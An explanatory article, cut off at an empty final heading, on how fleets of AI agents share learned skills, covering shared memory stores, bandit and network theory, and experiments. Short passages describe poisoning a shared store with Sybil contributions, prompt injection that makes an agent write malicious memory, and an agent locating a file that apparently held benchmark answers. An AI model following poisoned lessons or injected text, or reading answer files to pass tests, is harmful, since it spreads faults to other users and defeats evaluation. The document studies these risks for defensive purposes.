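# Pooled experience across fleets of deployed AI agents

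## How a fleet of agents shares what it learns

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task by taking actions. The model reads a request, picks an action, such as running a command or searching a website, then reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or gives up. Companies run many copies of the same agent at once. Each running copy is an agent instance, with its own user, task and session. A fleet is all the instances that read from one shared store, a collection of notes on how to do the work.

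Without some kind of store, an instance keeps nothing from earlier sessions. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, describes the underlying model as static and stateless. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and answering a request doesn't change them. Within a session, the agent can draw on the exchange so far because it stays in the context window, the text the model can read at one time. According to *Using agent memory*, developer documentation from the AI company Anthropic, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up in the last one is gone.

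Without a lasting record, an agent that works out on Monday why a build fails will have to work it out again on Tuesday, and so will every other copy that meets the same build. This repetition motivated *SkillClaw*, a system from Alibaba (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Users of the same agent do overlapping work, and their agents keep rediscovering the same failures and recoveries. Writing a discovery to a file outside the model preserves it, and other copies of the agent can then use it too.

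### One lesson and a thousand readers

In an invented example, a software project keeps the layout of its database in a schema file. A command called `generate` turns that file into code, and a command called `build` compiles the code into a program. The commands have to run in that order, but nobody has written this down.

An instance is asked to add a field to the customer records. It edits the schema file, runs `build`, and gets an error about a missing field. It tries two fixes, and neither works. Then it runs `generate`, runs `build` again, and the tests pass, ten minutes after it started.

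The record of that session, called a trajectory, contains the request, actions, tool results, and outcome. It has to include the intermediate steps because the agent's closing message tells the user only that the field is in place and the tests pass, not what order the commands ran in. SkillClaw keeps every tool call and every error for this reason. Its shared store holds skills, which are longer written procedures that an agent loads for a type of task. Ma and colleagues observe that most failures of a skill are procedural. A misordered tool call can make a task fail without leaving a trace in the final answer.

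The curator, a program that is usually a language model, then turns trajectories into lessons or skills and edits the store. SkillClaw's curator groups sessions by the skill they used and reads the successes and failures together, using the successes to identify which parts of the skill to leave alone and the failures to identify what to fix. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or do nothing if the evidence is thin. Sessions from many users help because one person's history seldom shows whether a fix is a general improvement or only suits that person's machine. For the build, the curator writes a one-line lesson: after any change to the schema file, run `generate` before `build`. It leaves out the name of the customer field.

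At night, SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of a skill on that day's tasks in idle user environments, and a model compares the outcomes for success and stability. If the new version does better, SkillClaw adds it to the store. Otherwise, it keeps the new version as a candidate, unavailable to users' agents. The decision to make a lesson available beyond the instance that produced it is called promotion.

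By the next day every agent has the updated store, though no agent reads all of it. In SkillClaw, the agent sees a catalogue of skills in its prompt and loads the ones that fit the task. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, which is designed for agents that serve different users and finds lessons by search instead. In the paper's experiments, the search gave the agent at most five entries, drawn from both the user's own lessons and everyone else's, so a shared lesson could help only if the search selected it.

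Suppose a thousand instances touch the schema file over the following month. If each spent ten minutes working out the order of two commands, the total would be about 167 hours. With the lesson in the store, the fleet spends only the first ten minutes plus the curator's time, and each later instance reads one line. The 167 hours is an upper limit, because some instances would have guessed the right order straight away. Their sessions also become trajectories, which go through the same process.

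### The same path with the order reversed

The curator could easily get the order wrong and write "run `build`, then `generate`". On a machine that has built the project before, this usually works, because `build` picks up the files left by the previous run of `generate`. It may even pass the nightly check, because on a machine with those leftover files it can beat the old skill, which never mentioned `generate`.

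Ma and colleagues argue that a store that accepts only improvements does not degrade over time. The reversed lesson shows that this argument holds only if the test tasks and machines resemble those on which agents will use the lesson after promotion.

The store then delivers the wrong lesson as effectively as it delivered earlier ones. On clean machines the build fails at once, and the agents lose a few minutes finding the right order despite the advice. These failures do less harm because they leave error messages in the trajectories, which the curator can use to correct the lesson. On used machines, after a schema change, `build` compiles the old layout and reports success. The instance tells its user that the build worked, and its trajectory is added to the store as further evidence for the wrong lesson. If the instance that wrote the lesson had kept it to itself, only one project would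 have had a bad build. Sharing it caused what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which several units fail together from one shared cause.

When someone eventually notices a bad lesson, fixing it depends on provenance, the record of which contributors and trajectories the lesson came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announces a memory service for developers, describes a log of which agent and session produced each memory, and a way to roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back removes the bad lesson from the store but doesn't fix programs that agents have already built and shipped, so how long the lesson stays in circulation matters at least as much as whether someone can delete it.

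The curator in this story made an honest error. Poisoning means deliberately contributing false or harmful material so that others learn from it, and it does not require access to the store itself. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read the public skills and contribute a limited share of the sessions, but cannot edit a skill or see the filters. Such an attacker influences the skills by repeating a behaviour in enough sessions for it to look like common practice. Registering several false identities, known as Sybils, makes this easier.

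A user may also contribute malicious content through no fault of their own. A web page can hold text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic warns developers that an agent tricked in this way could write malicious content into a store, where later sessions read it as trusted memory. Tests on ordinary tasks will catch many honest errors, but an attacker can choose material that passes them.

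### What a designer has to decide

Much of how a store behaves, for good lessons and bad, follows from a handful of choices.

Developers must decide what the agents share. Raw trajectories keep all the detail, including private detail, but they are long and hard to apply to a slightly different task. Lessons and skills are shorter, and a person can read, correct or delete them, but they include anything the curator misunderstood. Developers can also retrain the model's weights on the fleet's pooled data, as makers of robots and vehicles do, but nobody can then remove a single bad lesson by deleting a line. Hu and colleagues also separate general procedures from personal preferences within a lesson. A procedure for writing code may suit every employee of a company, while the contributor's favourite way of naming variables may not. ShareMem therefore stores the procedure with a reminder of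 which preferences to look up in the receiving user's own memory.

A lesson's scope is the set of instances it reaches, which may be those in one code repository, a team, a company, or the public. The build lesson belongs to one repository and would be useless or harmful in a project with different commands. Techstrong.it describes three tiers in cq, a store Mozilla.ai offers developers: the individual developer, the organisation, and a public commons. A narrow scope limits both the damage from a bad lesson and the benefit of a good one, and the curator cannot be sure which kind a lesson is when promoting it to a wider scope.

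Systems also differ in who can write to the shared store. In Anthropic's service, a session can write to an attached store unless the developer makes it read-only. Anthropic suggests an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also change. In SkillClaw, instances supply sessions and only the curator writes, so contributors have no write access, but the attacker described above doesn't need it.

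A test, a model or a person can approve a new lesson, or it can enter the store without approval. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and for workflows that several agents have found independently, then edits the store. The developer decides whether the edits take effect automatically or wait for review. Some stores also approve lessons more slowly, giving each one low confidence at first and raising it as others confirm the lesson. Peter Wilson, an engineer at Mozilla, described the idea on Techstrong.it as "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." The reversed build order is a problem for this approach, because the instances on used machines would all have confirmed it.

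Each of these safeguards slows the spread of lessons. The delay gives people a chance to catch a wrong lesson, but it also means more instances have to work out a correct one from scratch. The usual compromise is a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets the change first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong.

The table shows how four systems handle these questions. The cq row covers the hosted version at launch, as Mozilla.ai described it in *cq exchange*.

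| System | What instances share | Who can read it | Who writes | Who or what approves | When a change arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw (Ma and colleagues) | Skills | Every agent in the deployment | The curator, from all users' sessions | An automatic comparison of old and new versions | The next day |
| ShareMem (Hu and colleagues) | Lessons, without personal preferences | All users' agents, closest scope first | The curator, from edits it has already accepted for one user | A language model | In the online test, with later tasks |
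| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | Text files | Sessions to which the developer attaches the store | Any session with write access | Nobody, for an agent's direct writes | Direct writes stay in sync across sessions |
| cq (*cq exchange*) | Short "knowledge units" | Everyone for the commons, one user for a private space | Mozilla.ai for the commons, the user's agents for a private space | People | After review |

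### Teams, blackboards and robots

The agents in a fleet do separate jobs for separate people and need not know that the others exist. They share conclusions from finished work. A team of agents works on a single job. Anthropic's service also supports teams, letting a lead agent split a job among several specialists who work in parallel on a shared filesystem. Their shared memory holds the state of that job, such as who is doing what and what is ready. When two agents in a team build parts that must fit together, a bad part tends to show when they join them. Two agents in a fleet may follow the same bad lesson at different companies, but their work is never joined, so the mistake can't show up that way.

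The idea of a common memory began with teams of programs. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate programs for sounds, words and phrases. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains that these programs never communicated directly. Each wrote its guesses to a global database called the blackboard, where a guess about a syllable could trigger the program that looked for words. The system interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The same pattern still arises without planning. In *An Accidental Blackboard*, Edwards-Alexander (2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks set coding agents to work in one repository and built a system for handling airline disruptions in four days. The agents kept their plans in the repository. When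 one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone, and when it finished, they found notes on how it had done the work.

The idea of a fleet that shares what it learns came from robotics. An early landmark in cloud robotics, which gives robots computing power and data over a network, was RoboEarth, a European project to build a database that any connected robot could use. In *A World Wide Web for Robots*, Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) imagined one robot learning to serve a drink to a hospital patient and uploading what it knew, so that another robot new to the task could start from there. They tested parts of this idea. Robots of two makes took turns in a maze of 48 squares, each downloading a table of how well every move had worked so far and uploading an improved one, until all of them could take the shortest path. In another trial, a precise robot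 arm learned how a cupboard door swings, and a service robot with poorer sensors used the downloaded model to open the door. Waibel and colleagues expected sharing to create new and unexpected risks, though they thought the technical obstacles were far larger at the time. They also cautioned that more information does not automatically make a robot perform better.

An agent built on a language model can follow a paragraph of English, whereas a RoboEarth task description needed a formal language and matching skills on each robot. Tang and colleagues trace the shift from looking things up to learning from experience through systems such as Reflexion and ExpeL. Reflexion's agents reflect on their attempts in words and store the result, while ExpeL retrieves the most similar past successes to guide a new task. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps the pieces of code that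 worked. In these systems an agent learns from its own history, and SkillClaw and ShareMem make that history available to agents working for other people.

Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how often the promoted lessons are right, how much time a right one saves, and how much time a wrong one wastes. If 95 of every 100 are right, and a right one saves each reader ten minutes, pooling saves time on average as long as a wrong one wastes less than 190 minutes per reader. That threshold is the same for a fleet of any size, but a larger fleet can lose more at once. Agents that learn separately make their mistakes in different places and at different times, whereas a thousand agents reading one store can all make the same mistake within hours. Evidence is needed to set the real values in this calculation, and to show how much faster a fleet improves by pooling what it learns and how much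 more it can lose at once.

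## What theory says about learning together and learning apart

How much a fleet gains by pooling depends on how much each agent would otherwise lose to trial and error. Statisticians study that loss with a model called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull brings a reward and a little information about that one arm. A gambler who settles early on the arm that has paid best may miss a better one, but endless testing wastes money on bad arms. For an agent, the arms are different ways of doing a recurring task, and the reward is success at the task.

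Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Suppose one method succeeds on 95 percent of tasks and another on 85 percent. The gap between them, written Δ, is 0.1, so the agent loses one success on average for every ten times it uses the worse method. Regret after T tasks is the sum of these gaps over all the agent's choices.

Regret grows with the logarithm of T because the number of trials needed to rule out a worse method does. The probability that a method's observed success rate is off by Δ or more shrinks roughly as e^(−sΔ²), where s is the number of trials. An agent with T tasks needs to keep the chance of wrongly dropping the best method to about 1/T or less, because that mistake could lower its success rate on every remaining task. Setting e^(−sΔ²) equal to 1/T gives s = ln T / Δ², where ln is the natural logarithm. Each trial of a worse method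 adds Δ to the regret, so finding out that it is worse adds about ln T / Δ. Summed over all the worse methods, the regret is about C ln T, where C combines everything that doesn't depend on T.

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a bound of this form for agents that follow a standard rule called the upper confidence bound. The agent scores each method by its average result so far plus a bonus, then picks the method with the highest score. A method's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it and grows slowly while the agent uses other methods, so the agent never permanently abandons any method.

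### A thousand agents with the same problem

If N agents each do T tasks and learn alone, each loses C ln T, so the fleet loses N × C ln T. If every result instead reaches every agent before the next choice, the fleet has the same information as a single agent that has done all N × T tasks, so its total loss is about C ln(NT).

With 1,000 agents and 1,000 tasks each, ln T is 6.908, so the isolated agents together lose 6,908C. The pooled fleet loses C ln(1,000,000), or 13.8C, which is 500 times less. In the example with a gap of 0.1, C is roughly 1/Δ, or 10. The isolated agents would then have about 69,000 avoidable failures in a million tasks, and the pooled fleet would have about 138. These are long-run formulas, so the factor of 500 shows how the losses scale but doesn't predict the results of a real fleet.

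Agents can get most of the benefit of pooling without sharing every result. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) describes schemes that divide K options among n agents. Each agent keeps testing its own share of about K/n options and occasionally asks a random neighbour which option looks best. An agent working alone has regret of order K ln T / Δ. In these schemes, each agent's regret is of order (K/n) ln T / Δ, plus a one-off amount incurred while the agents learn the best option from one another. Summed over all n agents, the part that grows with T is about the same as the regret of one agent working alone.

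### When reports come late or tasks differ

The factor of 500 assumes that results arrive at once, that all agents face the same problem, and that everyone reports truthfully.

Delay in sharing results does the least damage. If the thousand agents each do ten tasks a day and their store updates overnight, as SkillClaw's does, the fleet does 10,000 tasks on the first day without any pooled results. If half of those tasks use the worse method, that adds 500 failures, which is more than three times what the ideal fleet loses in total but under one percent of the isolated agents' 69,000.

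Differences between tasks are more serious because the losses they cause keep growing. Suppose that the better method for most of the fleet is the worse one for 100 of the thousand agents, because their projects use other tools, and that the store averages everyone's results together. The majority's results then determine which method every agent uses, and the 100 lose an average of 0.1 successes per task. After 1,000 tasks each, they have had 10,000 avoidable failures, against about 6,900 if they had ignored the store. The fleet as a whole still has far fewer avoidable failures than it would if every agent learned alone. But the minority's losses grow in proportion to the number of tasks per agent, T, while the losses of agents learning alone grow only with ln T. After about 9,100 tasks per agent, the pooled fleet has lost more in total than it would have if every agent had learned alone.

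Two separate stores, one for each kind of project, would cut the total after 1,000 tasks each to about 250 failures, since each group would go through the failures of learning only once. In this model, a scope that is somewhat too narrow therefore adds few failures, while one that is too wide adds many. The hard part is telling which group a project belongs to. *MemCo* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which agents work in environments they have never encountered. It organises the experience of many agents into a common memory and gives each agent only a selection from it.

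### When some reports are false

One dishonest participant can cancel the whole benefit of communication when agents trust everybody. Vial and colleagues proved this in 2020 for agents that exchange recommendations and test every option recommended to them. The dishonest agent can do this just by recommending options at random. It eventually recommends every bad option to every honest agent, and each honest agent has to test each one often enough to reject it. Regret is then on the order of K ln T / Δ, the same as without communication, however many honest agents there are.

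Vial and colleagues' remedy is to block bad advisers temporarily. If an agent tries a recommended option but uses another option most in the following period, it ignores whoever made the recommendation. Blocks lengthen over time, with one imposed at time t lasting until about t². Honest agents that make early mistakes are therefore soon heard again, while agents that keep giving bad advice lose nearly all their influence. With K options, n honest agents and m malicious ones, regret grows with m + K/n instead of K. For 100 options, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, that means 14 instead of 100, ignoring constants. In simulations with those numbers, regret was less than half that of the scheme without blocking.

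Blocking can also backfire. In their 2022 paper, the same researchers arranged honest agents in a line, where each heard only from its immediate neighbours and from one malicious agent connected to all of them. The malicious agent could get the honest ones to keep blocking one another, and the time for the best option to reach the end of the line grew doubly exponentially with the line's length. The researchers fixed this by having each agent wait to block others until its own view of the best option had settled. Under the new rule, an agent's long-run regret depends only on the malicious agents directly linked to it. A shared store lacks this protection because it links every reader to every contributor.

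For agent lessons, the guarantee also requires that a reader know who contributed a lesson, which takes provenance, and notice when the lesson fails. The reversed build order would never have triggered a block, because it reported success on used machines. With 100 options and 25 honest agents, the guaranteed advantage over working alone disappears at 96 malicious participants, and an attacker who can register Sybils freely may easily reach that number.

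### Settling too early

The bandit calculation also assumes that someone keeps testing options that currently look worse. People and programs often choose only what looks best, and then fast sharing can do harm even when everyone is honest and has the same problem.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. They put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials come out mildly against it, which happens with probability 0.16. Once all four have heard both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the new treatment again. Further work with the old one reveals nothing about the new, so the error is permanent. If the most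 optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten such scientists, with random starting opinions, 10,000 times for each arrangement. In the cycle, each scientist saw the results of two neighbours, while in the complete network everyone saw all the results. The cycle reached the truth more often at every size he tried, but the complete network reached it faster. He also simulated every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. Sparse networks kept a run of unlucky results from spreading. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed course in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

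Like limited communication, strong initial opinions that are hard to change can keep a minority experimenting. This worked in Zollman's 2010 version of the model, where the scientists considered a range of possible success rates. But when the scientists had such opinions and also communicated little, the group never agreed.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) questioned how often any of this matters. They reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. In Zollman's original version, the new treatment succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51 percent, and disappeared at 52.5 percent and above. The advantage was larger when scientists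 collected less data per round and smaller in bigger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original rates, the complete network found the truth in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. However, the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

That trade-off is not worthwhile for most fleets. A fleet that settled a thousand such questions with full sharing would get about nine wrong, but it would have each answer roughly a hundred times sooner. The wrong answers would also do little harm, since choosing a method that succeeds 50 percent of the time over one that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time means one fewer success per thousand tasks. The exception is when a method can cause rare but serious harm. If a shortcut deletes a customer's data once in a thousand uses, the difference in success rate is just as hard to spot, but choosing the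 wrong method does far more damage.

How much the agents explore can also change which network does better. Rosenstock and colleagues examined a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight agents usually take the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one. The cycle earned more when agents tried the other option 5 percent of the time, but the complete network earned more when they did so 35 percent of the time. The difference again shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

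### Problems with many peaks

Much of what agents do is more complex than choosing between two treatments. Setting up a data pipeline involves many choices that affect one another, so a change that helps in one design may hurt in another. Researchers picture such a problem as a rugged landscape, where each combination of choices is a point and its quality is the height at that point. A searcher who improves one thing at a time can get stuck on a low peak, where every small change makes things worse even though there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

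In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching landscapes of this kind. Their agents copied a neighbour's solution if it was better and otherwise made small changes to their own. According to Barkoczi and Galesic's summary in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), agents who could see only a few near neighbours did better in the long run than agents who could all see one another. When all agents can see one another, they soon converge on the best peak anyone has found, and few keep looking for a higher one.

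An experiment with people found the opposite. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 solved a complex problem together, and compared eight networks. Groups did better in the networks that spread information quickly. But Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, held a data science competition in which the slower networks did better in every trial, on both the best solution found and the average one.

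Part of the disagreement comes from how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic reproduced both results in simulation by changing the copying rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the solution most others propose, and sparser groups do better when members copy whoever is doing best. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also distinguishes copying a finished solution from working on one jointly. In its simulations, sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks did better when agents mostly combined their different skills. Groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

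If a store gives every agent the top-rated lesson, all of them copy the best, and under that rule slower networks do better on rugged problems. A store can avoid this without restricting access. In Wu's simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted a random solution from those better than their own could outperform groups whose members always took the best one available. A store could do something similar by showing different agents different lessons that have beaten the current practice.

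### Language-model agents and the missing experimenter

Researchers have only begun to test whether a common memory makes language-model agents too alike. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (2026) argues that it does, and that agents should not share everything by default. Its system, DecentMem, gives each agent a private memory with one part for records of past tasks and another for untried ideas that a language model generates for new situations. A model scores the work, and each agent uses the scores to adjust how much it relies on each part. The paper reports that DecentMem performed better than centralised memory.

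This evidence applies only partly to fleets. DecentMem is for teams whose members have complementary roles, and a shared memory can make those roles less distinct. The copies in a fleet mostly start out identical, so they have less variety to lose. A shared store could also keep a collection of untried ideas, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to private memories alone.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) suggests that agents explore too little. In one of its settings, each agent had part of the background to a question, only some had the part that mattered, and agents chose which peers to consult. Agents guided only by a prompt often fixed on a single peer and did worse than if they had chosen at random. Even GPT-5, the strongest model tested, benefited from added mechanisms that made it explore. The experiment covered only the choice of peers, but an agent that chooses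 lessons the same way will follow the first one that seems to work.

Agents that read a shared store meet some of the assumptions behind the factor of 500. Delays are short, and agents in one code repository face much the same problem. But they explore too little, because an agent with a lesson in its prompt has little reason to try anything else. Its session adds evidence about the recommended method and none about the alternatives, so it behaves more like Zollman's researchers than like an agent following the upper confidence bound. Adding more agents may not solve this. Rosenstock and colleagues' big groups did well because each scientist contributed independent data from random starting opinions, whereas copies of one model tend to share first guesses and blind spots.

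A fleet can partly protect itself by setting aside a few tasks for the method that currently looks worse. In the running example, using 1 percent of a million tasks this way loses about 1,000 successes if the favoured method really is better, while a fleet stuck on the worse method would lose about 100,000. The experiment is worthwhile when the chance of being stuck is above roughly 1 percent. That chance is close to zero for a gap as wide as 0.1, according to Rosenstock and colleagues' results, provided that some agents try both methods at the start. If every copy of the model begins with the same preference, the fleet may never try the other method.

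## Experiments in which many users' agents edit one skill library

In the bandit models, agents gain a lot from pooling when they face the same problem, but can do worse when their problems differ. Measuring the effect for language-model agents requires comparing agents that learn together with similar agents that learn alone. The published test of SkillClaw lacks that comparison. Two later experiments include it and find average gains of roughly four to eight percentage points, though one suggests that much of the benefit disappears when different models use the same skills.

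### How SkillClaw's curator decides

SkillClaw's curator works from compressed sessions. A program reduces each session to a step-by-step trace, and a language model adds a summary of 8 to 15 sentences covering what the agent tried, which skills helped and where things went wrong. Sessions that share a skill form a group, and sessions that used none form another, which the curator searches for procedures worth turning into new skills.

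Ma and colleagues call a group of sessions with one skill a "natural ablation", after experiments that change one part of a system to see what that part does. These sessions are less controlled than such experiments because users, tasks and machines vary while the skill stays the same, so a failure may have nothing to do with the skill. The curator is therefore instructed to look for the cause first. It should edit the skill if the guidance was wrong or incomplete, leave it alone if the agent ignored correct guidance, and add at most a short note if an outside service was unreliable.

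When the curator edits a skill, it must make small changes and keep details such as addresses and file names unless several sessions show that they have changed. In one version of the system, the curator also saves the old text with a note of the evidence for the change, and must read those notes before editing the skill again. It can also rewrite only the description that agents see in the catalogue, which helps when a good skill keeps turning up for the wrong tasks.

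### Eight users over six days

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw on WildClawBench, a set of 60 tasks that agents carry out in a full Linux environment, typically in 15 to 50 steps. Eight simulated users worked through tasks for six days. One model, Qwen3-Max, ran the agents, edited the skills and judged the overnight comparisons. The table covers four of the benchmark's six categories, the only ones with published results.

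| Category | Day 1 score (%) | Day 6 score (%) | Nights with a new or revised skill | Nights on which one passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01 | 60.34 | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73 | 34.55 | 5 | 1 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57 | 21.80 | 6 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00 | 32.00 | 5 | 3 |

Scores rose in all four categories, though few updates passed the overnight test. Counting each category separately, the curator proposed updates on 19 nights, and they passed on only six.

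Most of the accepted skills were modest. One turned loose instructions for summarising Slack messages into an ordered procedure. Another instructed agents to confirm that a file exists before reading it, and a third to check the working folder before starting a creative task. The safety category includes tasks on prompt injection and leaked secrets, but its accepted skills covered what to do when Git, a version-control program, rejects an upload for lack of credentials, and how to copy a repository into the right folder. Like the build-order lesson, these are small facts about the environment that an agent would otherwise discover by failing. A more ambitious skill, for turning documents and videos into posters and web pages, failed the overnight test four times.

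A smaller test used three requests designed to isolate common failures. After one round of editing, the average score rose from 30.4 to 72.5 percent. Saving a report improved most, from 28.3 to 100 percent, because the agent mainly lacked details such as the right location and format. Working out deadlines improved only from 41.1 to 48.0 percent, because a skill can't improve an agent's reading of an ambiguous message as easily as it can supply a missing file path.

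### Would the agents have improved alone?

Neither test included users whose agents learned alone. Ma and colleagues compared later days with day 1, when the agents had only their initial skills. Eight agents with private libraries might also have learned to check that a file exists, since a single failure is enough to suggest it. The results show that better skills help on these tasks, but not how much of the gain came from pooling. Measuring that would have required running the same curator and overnight test separately for each user.

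The users also worked on the same benchmark throughout, and the accepted Slack skill is labeled with the name of a benchmark task. The scores therefore reflect improvement on familiar tasks, which is useful in a fleet whose users often ask for the same things but is weak evidence about new tasks. In one case study, an agent following a skill about searching nearby files found a file that, judging by its name, held the correct answers.

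Even an experiment with a control group can mislead if each group runs only once. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compared two systems whose agents operate desktop programs, one that built up a skill library and one whose library stayed empty. The system with the growing library scored higher in all four programs, by 5.7 to 18.6 points. In the word processor Writer, however, it was already 9.1 points ahead while both libraries were empty, so most of its later 11.8-point lead may have had nothing to do with skills. Three of SkillClaw's four gains are smaller than 9.1 points or only slightly larger, although the benchmarks are different.

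### Can a store get worse if it accepts only improvements?

Ma and colleagues' claim that the deployed skills do not degrade depends on the overnight test being able to detect an improvement. The experiment's records suggest that it often couldn't. On five nights there was no new skill in a category, so the system retested the existing ones. On two of those nights the unchanged skills scored higher than before, and the system recorded this as an acceptance.

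Those two retests account for 12.55 of the 36.38 points gained across the four categories, or about a third. The search and retrieval score rose from 30.00 to 34.55 percent after one of them. Safety and alignment made its whole gain, from 24.00 to 32.00 percent, after the other, although the system had accepted updates on the three previous nights without any change in the score. The earlier updates may have contributed, but the timing makes it impossible to separate their effect from chance.

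On the other three nights, the retest did not beat the earlier result and the published score did not change. The daily figures therefore appear to show the best reading so far, which cannot fall even if the skills get worse. This can substantially overstate a library's performance. If its true score is 30 and its readings vary around that with a standard deviation of four points, the best of five readings will average about 34.7.

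The same bias affects the choice of skills, because a system that tries many edits and keeps the highest-scoring ones tends to keep edits that scored well by luck. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in agents that edit their own skills. Its baseline system accepted any edit that raised the average score on validation tasks. Accepted edits broke between 2.5 and 42.8 percent of the tasks that the old skill could already solve, depending on the model and benchmark. The average can rise despite this damage, for example when an edit fixes ten tasks and breaks nine.

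SAGE compares the old and new skills task by task and accepts an edit only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain. Suppose an edit fixes five tasks and breaks three. If wins and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur 36 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the edit helps. Eight wins and no losses would occur only 0.4 percent of the time. This stricter rule reduced the share of broken tasks in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. It also produced the best final score in all 20, which suggests that the baseline's extra edits did more harm than good. SkillClaw's overnight test also considers stability and has a language model make the final decision, so these rates may not apply to it, but it is subject to the same kind of noise.

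*EvoSkill v2* (2026) takes the opposite approach and accepts every edit, because with one attempt per task, chance can easily decide whether a candidate passes. The system then checks what each edit breaks and lets later revisions repair it. In all six runs, the validation score was higher at the end than with no skills. This policy is reasonable on a benchmark, where a bad edit wastes only a few practice attempts, but in a fleet, users would suffer the failures until the curator noticed them.

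A strict test may also reject good skills. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested ways of learning from experience on simulated trading tasks. The agents could generate candidate skills that brought substantial gains on unseen tasks, but the skills they selected consistently brought smaller gains. Some of the proposals that SkillClaw rejected on 13 nights may also have been worth keeping. More attempts per task would help a system tell good edits from lucky ones, but would require more computing.

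### Sharing edits instead of sessions

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did compare pooled with isolated learning, using a different design. Each client (one user's agent and its library) keeps its trajectories to itself and sends the server only a patch, which a language model on the client's side writes after a task. The patch lists skill files to add, change or delete, and includes the task's score and a one-sentence explanation.

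An agent on the server keeps a table of which clients can handle which kinds of work, and keeps notes on how each client tends to fail. It then edits each client's library separately. In one run, it noted that the client using Qwen3.6-Plus did best with short numbered steps and poorly with longer documents. A procedure that works for one client may therefore reach another in rewritten form, or not at all.

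The experiment used SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families, such as capacity planning and document repair. Three clients started with empty libraries and worked through each family from easy to hard. In the isolated condition, each client updated its library only from its own trajectories. With three identical clients, pooling raised the average success rate from 37.4 to 45.8 percent, or about 14 more tasks per client. The average gain was 5.8 points when the clients used different models, and 4.8 when they also ran different agent software. In that last setting, pooling also cut the clients' model costs per solved task by 11 to 37 percent, not counting the server agent's costs.

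One capacity-planning task shows how a client could benefit from a shared skill library. The instructions gave a single total for the existing backlog plus the first week's demand. The isolated client using the model Kimi K2.5 had a skill that included a final check of the total but no method for splitting it, and the client counted the demand twice. In the pooled condition, the Kimi client had a formula for the split. The Qwen client had written that formula for one particular week after an earlier task and later generalised it.

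Pooling also caused failures. The server gave the Kimi client a table of field names that another client had compiled from earlier tasks. When a new task involved data-centre servers, which the table didn't cover, the Kimi client used generic names and failed. The Qwen client had never received the table, so it read the required names from the task and succeeded. In the setting with different models and software, 21 of the 60 combinations of client and task family improved with pooling, 8 got worse and 31 stayed the same. Because each family has only eight or nine tasks, many of those changes are a difference of one task.

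It is also unclear how much of the average gain came from the other clients' experience. The pooled libraries had a capable server agent that planned its edits, removed duplicates and kept notes, while the isolated clients used simpler updates. The isolated Kimi client added warnings after each failure, and its capacity-planning skill grew to 207 lines, compared with 134 in the pooled condition. Giving each isolated client a server agent would show how much of the difference came from better editing.

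Yang and colleagues checked their results against repeated runs of the isolated clients on only five task families. The average gain there was 14.35 points (95 percent confidence interval 9.17 to 19.62). The whole interval is above the 5.8-point average for all 20 families, so those five were unusually favourable. An appendix mentions "the run that supplied the best performing cell", which suggests that some of the pooled scores may be the best of several attempts.

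### One library or several

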